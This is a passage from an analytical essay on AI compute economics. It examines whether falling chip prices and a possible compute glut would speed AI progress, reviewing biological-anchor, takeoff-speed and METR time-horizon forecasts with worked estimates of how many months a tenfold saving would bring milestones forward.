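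DeepSeek is a weaker test of whether efficiency caused the increase in spending. Epoch AI saw V3 as an example of ordinary progress, in a field where the compute needed for a given result was already falling about threefold a year. Llama was also easy to beat on efficiency, because it used its whole network for every token. If companies had planned for ordinary progress, they had little reason to change their budgets because of DeepSeek. Developers were also finding new uses for compute, such as models that reason at length and agents that work for hours, so spending might have risen just as fast without DeepSeek.

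The best argument that demand could saturate comes from the history of computing. Computers grew from a negligible part of the American economy in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, as the cost of a calculation fell enormously. Computing kept getting cheaper after that, but its share of GDP fell, to about 0.6% in early 2025 according to Epoch AI. One explanation is that most people who wanted a computer or a phone already had one and had little use for a second. AI could follow the same path if it remained mainly a tool for answering questions. Once everyone had a good assistant, halving its cost would mostly halve the number of chips it needed.

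Epoch AI thinks AI will escape this pattern if it can do most of the work that people do. Wages are about 60% of US GDP, so spending on compute could in principle grow 100-fold before it matched them. That ceiling is for a technology that can replace nearly all labour, and demand could still grow unevenly on the way there. A forecaster could reasonably use an elasticity somewhat above 1 over a decade and still allow for a year or two when it is below 1.

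### What a bust would leave behind

People who expect an AI bust often compare it with the overbuilding of fibre-optic cable around 2000. American telecoms companies laid tens of millions of miles of fibre in the late 1990s, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. By common estimates, less than 5% of it was in use in 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt that year, and networks sold for a small fraction of what they had cost. Cheap capacity then helped online video and other services grow.

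The comparison with fibre works less well for chips. Fibre can stay in the ground for decades, and engineers can make an old cable carry more data by replacing the equipment at each end. An AI chip can't be upgraded this way. If price-performance keeps growing at 49% a year, chips bought five years after a bust would provide about seven times as much computing per dollar as chips bought just before it. If energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, they would also provide more than three times as much per unit of electricity. A site with limited power would therefore have a good reason to replace its old chips even if they had cost nothing.

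Some evidence suggests that chips stay useful longer than their owners once expected. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models supports the value of older Nvidia chips. It finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model, and that companies can save more by running it on rented hardware. The renewal of CoreWeave's A100 contracts is consistent with this. But both findings come from a year of shortage, when customers took whatever chips they could get. Anthropic is returning 50,000 H200s, which suggests that older chips may be the first to lose customers as supply improves.

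A bust could also reduce the compute available later. If total capacity normally doubled every year, a year without new building would leave half the compute forecasters had expected, and chipmakers that had cut investment would need time to recover. Forecasters should therefore not treat a glut in 2027 as a lasting increase in compute when they make predictions for 2030.

The buildings, grid connections and power equipment are the closest equivalent to fibre. They account for roughly a third of spending on a data centre and outlast a generation of chips. Getting them for free would cut the cost of a chip-hour by only about 19%. The larger benefit would be time, because a company with an empty building and a working power supply can install new chips in months instead of waiting years for a grid connection.

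## How far more compute by itself brings capable AI closer

The effect of a compute surplus on AI timelines depends on how much of AI progress comes from compute. Cheaper chips would bring every milestone forward if larger training runs were all that mattered, but would change much less if progress depended mostly on new ideas. Several well-known forecasts include assumptions about this, and some are now old enough to compare with what happened.

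### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimates when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It estimates how much compute the training would take, projects how much a developer could buy each year, and finds the date when that would be enough.

Nobody knew how much compute transformative AI would need, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used biology as a guide. For a neural network about as powerful as a human brain, the estimate is

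$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the computing the model does for each second of its experience. Cotra's central value is 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, about 3×10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's connections. *KP*^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, based on experiments with smaller models. *H* is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience needed for each example. It might be one second for predicting the next word, but months or years for learning to run a long project, because the model gets feedback on its performance only after that long.

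Cotra considered every horizon from one second to several years plausible. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the choice of horizon alone moves the median requirement from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. Other anchors use the information in the human genome, the computing a brain does in one lifetime, and all the computing that animal brains did during evolution. The weighted combination has a median of roughly 10^35 FLOP, but *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that the distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

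In the rest of the model, hardware and algorithms improve at the steady rates given earlier, each doubling about every 2.5 years. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that cost also doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of GDP.

A rough version of the calculation starts in 2025, when $1 billion bought about 6×10^26 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour. Five years of algorithmic progress at Cotra's rate makes that worth four times as much, or 2.5×10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms. A run of 10^35 FLOP is 40 million times larger, or about 25 doublings. Three factors that each double every 2.5 years provide six doublings every five years, so available compute reaches 10^35 FLOP after 21 years, in 2046. The full model also includes limits on spending and hardware, and it gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological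 Anchors*.

### Which assumptions were wrong

Cotra's date now looks much too late, mostly because of one input. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the forecast using a comparison that John Crox made with data from Epoch AI. The table combines the review's figures with the price and cost estimates from earlier sections.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
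| Computation per dollar | Up 32% a year | Up 49% a year since 2023 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | About $800 million for a run the size of Grok 4's |
| Progress in algorithms | About 30% a year | About 200% a year |
| Effective compute | Up 3.6-fold a year | Up 10.7-fold a year |

Cotra's spending forecast was impressive for 2020. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her inputs with those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was only $35 million.

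Each year, effective compute grew by a factor three times as large as the forecast implied. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 in this error, and physical compute, including longer training runs, for a factor of 1.3. After five years, the error compounds to about 230 times as much effective compute as expected, with algorithms contributing a factor of 65 and physical compute a factor of only 3.5.

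Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years because researchers can work directly towards a narrow benchmark, which they cannot do for transformative AI. Even the unadjusted rate, a 68% efficiency gain each year, was far below actual progress at the frontier. Astral Codex Ten explains that matching AlexNet was an easy task with less room for improvement. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

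It is harder to say whether the training requirement was too high or too low. The longest horizons now look too pessimistic, because models that learn mainly by predicting the next token, with further training on whole tasks, can complete work that takes people hours. But Cotra assumed that training data grows more slowly than the number of parameters, and later experiments found that the two should grow at the same rate, as readers of her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) pointed out. That finding means a brain-sized model would take more compute to train, but it suggests that a smaller model with more data could do the same job. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to about 2040.

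Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research noted that the model used single values for important rates when it should have used ranges, so its forecast was probably overconfident. The single values also made the model's error harder to see, because a range for algorithmic progress would have shown how much the forecast date depended on it.

### Does the brain tell us how much compute AI needs?

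Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected to the whole method. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. When it arrives depends on the available hardware, on how much people know about building AI, and on how much hardware they need at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available hardware but know little about the other two.

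In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a brain does about 10^13 operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would follow. Supercomputers reached that speed on time, but human-level AI didn't arrive when he expected.

Yudkowsky also doubts that extra compute can substitute for missing ideas at a fixed rate. If better algorithms only halve the compute needed every two to three years, researchers using 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo, the 2016 program that beat a leading Go champion, with perhaps 8 to 16 times as much compute. He finds this absurd because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers. He argues that the developers of AGI will use compute differently from how Cotra imagined, so her estimate is a poor guide to how much they will need.

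Defenders of the report replied that it gives a rough upper limit on when capable AI will arrive. They argued that once somebody can afford to train AI by a known but expensive method, somebody will do so, unless a cheaper method has already worked. New ideas would therefore make the report's date too late, and an error in a known direction is more useful than an unpredictable one. According to the report, its probabilities were likely to be too low for later decades, because researchers might have found a different route by then.

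An upper limit is useful only if the compute-heavy method would work at all. Yudkowsky also doubted that it would, and suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. That now looks wrong, although today's models are not a perfect test because they also use training methods that GPT-3 lacked. Astral Codex Ten finds that progress up to 2026 was mostly smooth and had not required a new paradigm. The biggest break in the trend came around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more compute while answering.

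Yudkowsky was right, however, that the date was too late. His example of a method that might need less compute was the mixture-of-experts model. He doubted it would lead anywhere, but it is now common. It also fits reasonably well into an estimate of algorithmic progress, and that fit supports Cotra's approach more than Yudkowsky's.

The difference between an upper limit and a prediction matters for a surplus because cheaper hardware brings forward the date when the expensive method becomes affordable, but may bring forward the arrival of capable AI by less. This would happen if developers first succeeded with a method that needs less hardware but depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

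### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a way to think about the compute requirement without comparing AI to the brain. He imagines that in 2016 all computers suddenly become a trillion times faster (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs), with memory and connections to match. Researchers then have until the end of 2020 to use this power, and they know everything that real researchers knew in 2020. A project that used 10^23 FLOP in reality could use 10^35 in this scenario.

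One of his imagined systems, OmegaStar, is a brain-sized version of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Its developers train it on all 30,000 games in an online store, giving it as much practice at each as AlphaStar had at StarCraft. That would take 10^34 FLOP, a tenth of the budget, and they could use the rest to teach it to predict text, images and video.

Another system starts with GPT-7, a language model with 10^17 parameters that learns from the world's text, audio and video. Users build a library of small jobs for it, such as breaking a question into parts or checking a claim. They then connect many copies into a kind of bureaucracy that can plan and carry out long tasks. They run 50,000 versions of this bureaucracy, keep the best and repeat the process.

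Kokotajlo also imagines evolving intelligence in a detailed virtual world. Cotra estimates that repeating evolution would take about 10^41 FLOP, so the project would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo thinks this might be possible if the developers started with large-brained animals and rewarded them for solving puzzles rather than for having offspring.

Kokotajlo then asks how likely something transformative would be to appear in this world by the end of 2020. He answers 90%, or 99% if he ignores other people's views. Cotra's median requirement of roughly 10^35 FLOP implies an answer of about 50%. Kokotajlo calculates that someone who answers 80% but otherwise accepts Cotra's model should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050.

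A review published with the essay praises it for starting from a given amount of compute and considering what people could do with it. Forecasters more often start from a technology and estimate how much compute it needs, which assumes that building it would be a sensible use of that compute. This is a good argument against taking the evolution anchor literally, since anyone with 10^41 FLOP would probably find a better use for it than simulating evolution.

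GPT-7, one of the imagined systems, would need about 10^17 pieces of training data, but a reader of Cotra's 2022 update cites an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text, about 30,000 times less. Audio and video would fill part of the gap, and the game-playing and evolution projects would create their own data. The five projects are also not fully independent, because OmegaStar and GPT-7 both depend on methods from 2020 continuing to improve at scales nobody had tried. If the methods didn't keep improving, both projects would probably disappoint.

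Progress since then makes 50% look too low. Grok 4's training run took about 5×10^26 FLOP in 2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year after 2020, that run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, around a million times less than Kokotajlo's budget of 10^35. Even if the best models of late 2026 are another ten or a hundred times further along, they are far short of that budget. Yet AI has already solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because 2020 methods with more compute might never have matched what newer methods can do.

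The thought experiment supposes a trillion times more compute, which is twelve tenfold increases. A tenfold surplus is only one of those, so someone can be almost certain that a trillion times more compute would be enough for capable AI and still expect ten times more to make a modest difference.

### When AI speeds up its own development

Cotra's model assumes that hardware and algorithms improve at a set pace. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) lets that pace depend on what AI can already do. It measures AI's ability by the share of mental tasks AI can readily perform, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. By default, it assumes that training AI to do all of these tasks would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that training AI to do 20% of them would take 10,000 times less.

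In the model, spending, hardware and automation reinforce one another. As AI becomes more useful, companies spend more on it. AI also does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, so both improve faster. Developers can then train more capable models, which automate more research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI takes about three years to go from 20% of jobs to all of them.

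Cheaper hardware affects this loop in several places, because the same budget pays for a larger training run, more experiments and more copies of the finished AI. In the model, AI fully automates a task only if there is enough compute to run copies that replace everyone who does it. If hardware became ten times cheaper and companies could use all the extra chips, the largest training run would grow by a quarter of the distance, measured in factors of ten, between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate 100%. The resulting automation would speed up research, so the eventual effect would be somewhat larger.

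The cost of running AI matters less than you might expect. Davidson estimated that renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, less than many workers earn. The same calculation gives about $6 for H100s rented at $2 an hour and running at 35% of their peak speed. When AI still can't do a job at that price, the obstacle is mostly the AI's ability, and cheaper compute helps mainly by allowing better training and more experiments.

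Davidson also warns that demand could push chip prices back up if AI were adding trillions of dollars to the economy.

Davidson's model originally put full automation at around 2040. Astral Codex Ten reports that Crox's update with Epoch AI's numbers gives about 2030. Faster growth in compute and algorithms alone moves the date to late 2034. The update also cuts the compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP, based on a judgement that 2024 models could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone moves the date to 2032. The compute requirement, which nobody can measure directly, therefore affects the result at least as much as the growth rates do.

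### How newer forecasts treat compute

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works, sets the requirement differently. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) takes the trend in time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete, and extends it to the point where AI could replace a company's programmers. This avoids guessing how AI compares with a brain, but still assumes that the trend on a set of coding tasks will continue and that someone can pick the right endpoint.

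Compute remains important in this model, and its growth may slow as developers reach limits on chips, energy and investment. But in most simulations, the majority of progress towards AGI comes from software. Once AI has automated coding, researchers run short of compute for experiments, so further speeding up coding helps less and less. Research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, then matters more.

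The project's earlier model forecast that AI would become a superhuman programmer in 2027 or 2028, while the new one gave a median of 2032. Most of the change came from modeling differently how AI speeds up research, and the outlook for chips did not change much.

These results seem to conflict with those of Mertens and colleagues, who attributed 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. However, that study compared models over a fairly short period, while a forecast depends on growth over time. In Crox's comparison, physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold. Measured in doublings, physical compute supplied 54% of the growth in effective compute. Cheaper hardware, at about 1.4-fold a year, supplied only about a seventh of the total.

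This leaves out an indirect effect. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so some of the progress credited to software would not have happened without that compute. A seventh is therefore probably too low an estimate of hardware's full contribution, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

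| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
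| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Some predictions held up well. Todd correctly expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, and his own revenue forecast may prove too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median answers to its survey were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, they expected 62%, well below the actual 82%. People may predict the next year reasonably well and still underestimate progress over longer periods.

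Todd doesn't try to separate the effects of compute and algorithms, but his explanations of his forecasting errors give some clues. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread low test scores, which can climb very quickly because a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. That mistake would have made his forecasts too slow even if he had known exactly how much compute developers would have.

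Cheaper hardware explains little of the faster trend, because price-performance has improved only slightly faster than its older rate of about 40% a year. New methods explain more of it. Developers learned to train models through trial and error on difficult problems and to let them reason for longer before answering. These methods use a lot of compute, so the extra chips helped, but only once developers had the methods.

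The record suggests that anyone estimating the effect of a surplus should be at least as careful about algorithms as about chip prices. Repeating Cotra's error of assuming algorithmic progress of 30% a year when the true rate is 200% would understate effective compute 12-fold after three years, more than a tenfold hardware surplus would add. If algorithmic progress slowed from 200% to 30% a year, the slowdown would cancel out a tenfold surplus in slightly less than three years.

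## How many years a given saving would bring forward

How much sooner a saving would bring capable AI depends mainly on how fast compute is already growing. If developers were going to have ten times as much compute in 17 months anyway, a tenfold fall in price would put them about 17 months ahead.

### One fall in price, or a faster fall every year

Suppose compute suddenly costs 1/*k* of what a forecast assumed, and developers keep to their planned budgets. Each training run is then *k* times as large as planned. If training compute was growing by a factor *g* a year, a run of any given size arrives earlier by this many years:

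$$T = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold saving equals 1.4 years of growth and a hundredfold saving 2.9 years. Even a thousandfold saving would equal only 4.3 years.

These answers are small because developers have scaled up training runs mostly by spending more. Performance per dollar grows 49% a year, so it takes 5.8 years to grow tenfold. A tenfold surplus would therefore put chip prices 5.8 years ahead of schedule but training runs only 1.4 years ahead, and the second figure is the relevant one for AI timelines. If compute in December 2029 were ten times cheaper than it is today, the surplus over the trend would be only threefold, which would bring training runs forward by about eight months.

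With a faster yearly fall in price, the surplus builds up gradually from nothing. If computation per dollar doubled every year instead of growing by 49%, the same budgets would make training compute grow 6.7-fold a year. A run planned for five years from now would happen after 4.2 years, and one planned for ten years from now after 8.5. The faster fall shortens every wait by about 15%, whereas a single tenfold fall takes 1.4 years off any wait at least that long.

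A tenfold surplus would take nearly eight years of such doubling. Someone who mistakes one unusually good generation of chips for a new trend will therefore expect far too large a surplus by the mid-2030s. The opposite mistake, treating a new trend as a single improvement, leads to too low an estimate.

### Why a slowdown makes a saving worth more

A tenfold saving brings progress forward by more years if compute is growing slowly, because tenfold growth would otherwise have taken longer. Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only while developers keep taking a larger share of the chips or training for longer.

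Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year until the end of 2027. The world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, and the company's share of it would grow 1.5-fold. After 2027, Dean expected limits on silicon wafers to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips also kept improving 1.35-fold a year, as Dean assumed, the total computing power produced would grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

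| Yearly growth in compute | Threefold saving | Tenfold saving | Hundredfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (frontier training runs since 2020) | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 3.4-fold (the leading company, in Dean's forecast) | 0.9 years | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |
| 2.5-fold (new chips since 2024) | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 1.7-fold (new chips after 2027, on Dean's assumptions) | 2.1 years | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
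| 1.49-fold (better chips on a fixed budget) | 2.8 years | 5.8 years | 11.5 years |

Suppose some milestone needs training runs 1,000 times as large as today's. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, developers would reach it in early 2031, or in late 2029 with a tenfold saving. If growth instead dropped to 1.7-fold a year at the end of 2028, they would reach it in late 2035, or in mid-2031 with the saving. The same saving brings the milestone forward three times as far in the second case because it replaces growth that would have been slower.

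But cheaper chips let developers keep adding compute only if growth slows because they run out of money. If they run out of wafers or electricity, a lower price gives them no more compute, though a chip that did ten times as much with the same silicon and power would. The largest numbers in the table are therefore also the most likely to be unattainable.

### Time horizons

The formula gives the date when a certain amount of compute becomes available. To estimate when AI will reach a certain ability, forecasters often use the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of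 success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would take, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they can do. The tasks are self-contained and mostly easy to score, and the human times are closer to those of a new contractor than of someone who knows the project. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI can do half of everything a professional does in two hours.

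METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the best models' time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The 131-day estimate has an interval of 107 to 161 days. The same calculation on the previous set of tasks gave 165 days, so the choice of tasks noticeably affects the trend.

METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The article gives the doubling time in the earlier plot as four months, close to the 131-day estimate. Models did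 worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

The length of any one model's horizon is quite uncertain. METR (2026) explains that the suite had only about 230 tasks, which often leaves an error of a factor of two in either direction. It also reports that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. In May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

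However, the effect of a saving depends more on the doubling time than on the length of the time horizon, and the doubling time seems more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for failed human attempts. This changed the horizons by up to a factor of 2.3, but it changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

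The recent trend still warrants caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR estimated time horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025), so the trend since 2023 includes that whole easier stretch.

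Naam (2026) raises a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would delay useful AI without changing how many months a saving would bring it forward. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If so, the doubling times above are too short for real work.

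### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that connects the two trends. It starts with two equations:

$$H = F(AC) \qquad\qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} X^{\lambda}$$

*H* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the gain from algorithms, so *AC* is effective compute. In the first equation, the horizon is an unspecified function of effective compute. In the second, algorithms improve faster when developers have more experimental compute, *X*. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

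Now suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate too only if the growing difficulty of finding ideas exactly offsets the growing number of experiments. That happens when

$$r_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, r_X$$

where each *r* is a growth rate. If algorithms are improving more slowly than this, they speed up, and if they are improving faster, they slow down. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that while compute grows as fast as it has been, half of any gap closes within months.

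If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate *r*, the growth rate of the time horizon is

$$r_H = \gamma \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) r$$

Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at fairly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this can only happen if γ is constant, which makes the time horizon's growth rate proportional to that of compute. If compute's growth rate halves, the time horizon's doubling time goes from seven months to fourteen.

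The second equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial. Whitfill and colleagues left this out partly for simplicity, and they state that the omission rules out AI research speeding itself up through software alone.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. The researchers plotted time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales and fitted one slope to all the data, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. Across 30 data points, the slope explained about 91% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels (R² of 0.906).

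The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model short of data. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training error. This improved the fit to 0.949, and they report γ as 0.454.

That is a decent fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the 30 points are weaker evidence than their number might suggest, because they come from only two model families and most of the horizons are inferred from benchmark scores. The researchers used METR's tasks to measure horizons directly only for the Llama models, and did so less carefully than usual. A curve that bends downwards fits slightly better, at 0.972.

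The model also implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, close to other estimates. But the 95% interval for that figure runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the agreement adds little confidence.

### What a slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this forecast, AI can complete one-month tasks half the time by 2033, instead of by 2029 if past trends had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years, because the higher standard takes longer to reach and more of the remaining progress comes after the slowdown.

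If γ falls as compute grows, the delays get longer. With the downward-bending curve, one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

The dates in this forecast already look too late, because the forecast uses the seven-month doubling time. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, a horizon of 5.3 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days from there, it reaches a working month of 167 hours in about September 2027. A slowdown that starts in 2028 would not delay that milestone, though it would delay later ones.

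### A tenfold saving in the same model

The model can also estimate the effect of a surplus. Suppose that compute becomes permanently ten times cheaper today, that budgets do not change, and that developers can use the extra chips at once. Suppose also that they divide compute between training and experiments as before. A reasonable value for λ/β is 0.95, which Whitfill and colleagues take from an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

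The first gain comes from larger training runs. With ten times the training compute and the same algorithms, the time horizon grows by a factor of 10^0.454, or 2.8. That is one and a half doublings, which would otherwise take about six and a half months at 131 days per doubling.

The second gain comes later. Developers also have ten times as much compute for experiments, which eventually makes their algorithms about 9 times (10^0.95) as efficient as they would have been. If β is 1, the advantage is roughly fivefold after six months and sevenfold after a year. The full efficiency gain multiplies the time horizon by another 2.7, for a total gain of 7.7-fold, or almost three doublings.

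| Doubling time of the horizon | Gain from larger training runs | Total gain once algorithms catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 10 months | 19 months |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 6 months | 13 months |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 4 months | 9 months |

A hundredfold saving would double every figure in the table. When the trend is faster, a saving brings progress forward by fewer years, because AI would have made the same gains sooner anyway.

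On the long-run trend, the total is close to the 17 months from the simple formula. This is because, if algorithms depend only on compute, a world with ten times the compute eventually follows the same path as before, ahead by the time compute takes to grow tenfold. This holds for any γ and any shape of *F*. The formula therefore already includes the gain from better algorithms in this case, and adding that gain to the 17 months would count it twice.

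The saving would bring timelines forward by less if algorithms would have improved threefold a year however much compute developers had. Effective compute would then be growing 15-fold a year, so a tenfold saving would put it only ten months ahead. The answer could therefore change by more than half a year depending on how much the search for better algorithms speeds up when compute is cheaper.

The recent trend gives 13 months instead of 17 because time horizons have grown faster than the model predicts. A doubling time of 131 days means almost sevenfold growth a year, which would require compute to grow about ninefold a year with the values above. New training methods probably account for much of the difference. The better estimate is 17 months if those methods made AI's abilities more sensitive to compute, and 13 months if they would have worked just as well without more compute. Either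 way, a tenfold saving that developers could use immediately seems likely to bring AI progress forward by a year or a little more.

### What breaks the estimate

Real developers could not use the extra chips immediately. If they have to wait *d* years, and a milestone was due in *M* years, the saving brings it forward by at most

$$\min\left(\frac{\ln k}{\ln g},\; M-d\right)$$

or not at all if *d* is longer than *M*. On the 131-day trend, AI would complete tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, around the end of 2028. A tenfold saving could move that to around the end of 2027 if the chips were running within a few months. If they had to wait two years for a new building and its power supply, the saving would come too late to make any difference. Milestones expected in the next two years are thus the hardest to bring forward, however cheap compute becomes.

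Electricity supply could also limit the final amount of compute. If it cut a fivefold surplus to 2.4-fold, the formula would put the time brought forward at six and a half months.

Developers cannot make up for missing chips by training for longer. A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would take 100,000 H100s more than four and a half years, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. A modestly longer run is possible, but four extra months of training would cancel four months of the time saved. If longer runs have contributed to the fivefold yearly growth, that contribution must end at some point. If it has been a factor of 1.2 a year, for instance, growth would then drop to about 4.2-fold, and a tenfold saving would bring a model forward by 1.6 years instead of 1.4.

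Larger training runs also need more data. If data grows in step with parameters, a run with ten times the compute needs roughly three times the data. The flattening among the Llama models suggests what happens when only the parameters increase. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists data among the possible bottlenecks to AI progress, but it also cites research finding that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. Developers can also use compute to make data, and Dean expected the leading company to use 20% of its compute for this by 2027. A shortage of data would therefore reduce the first gain in the table more than the second.

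The calculation assumes that developers would divide the extra compute as they divide compute now, but they may not. In one version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of research compute. If a company kept its training runs the same size and used a tenfold saving entirely for experiments, it would have 11 times as much experimental compute. The model then gives a total gain of about six months instead of 13, and none of the six would come immediately.

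Developers may cut their budgets as prices fall. A *k*-fold saving raises compute by a factor of $k^{\varepsilon}$, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, so the time saved is proportional to ε. At an elasticity of 0.5, the 17 months gained with a constant budget would become eight and a half. At an elasticity above 1, developers would gain more than 17 months if they could get the chips.

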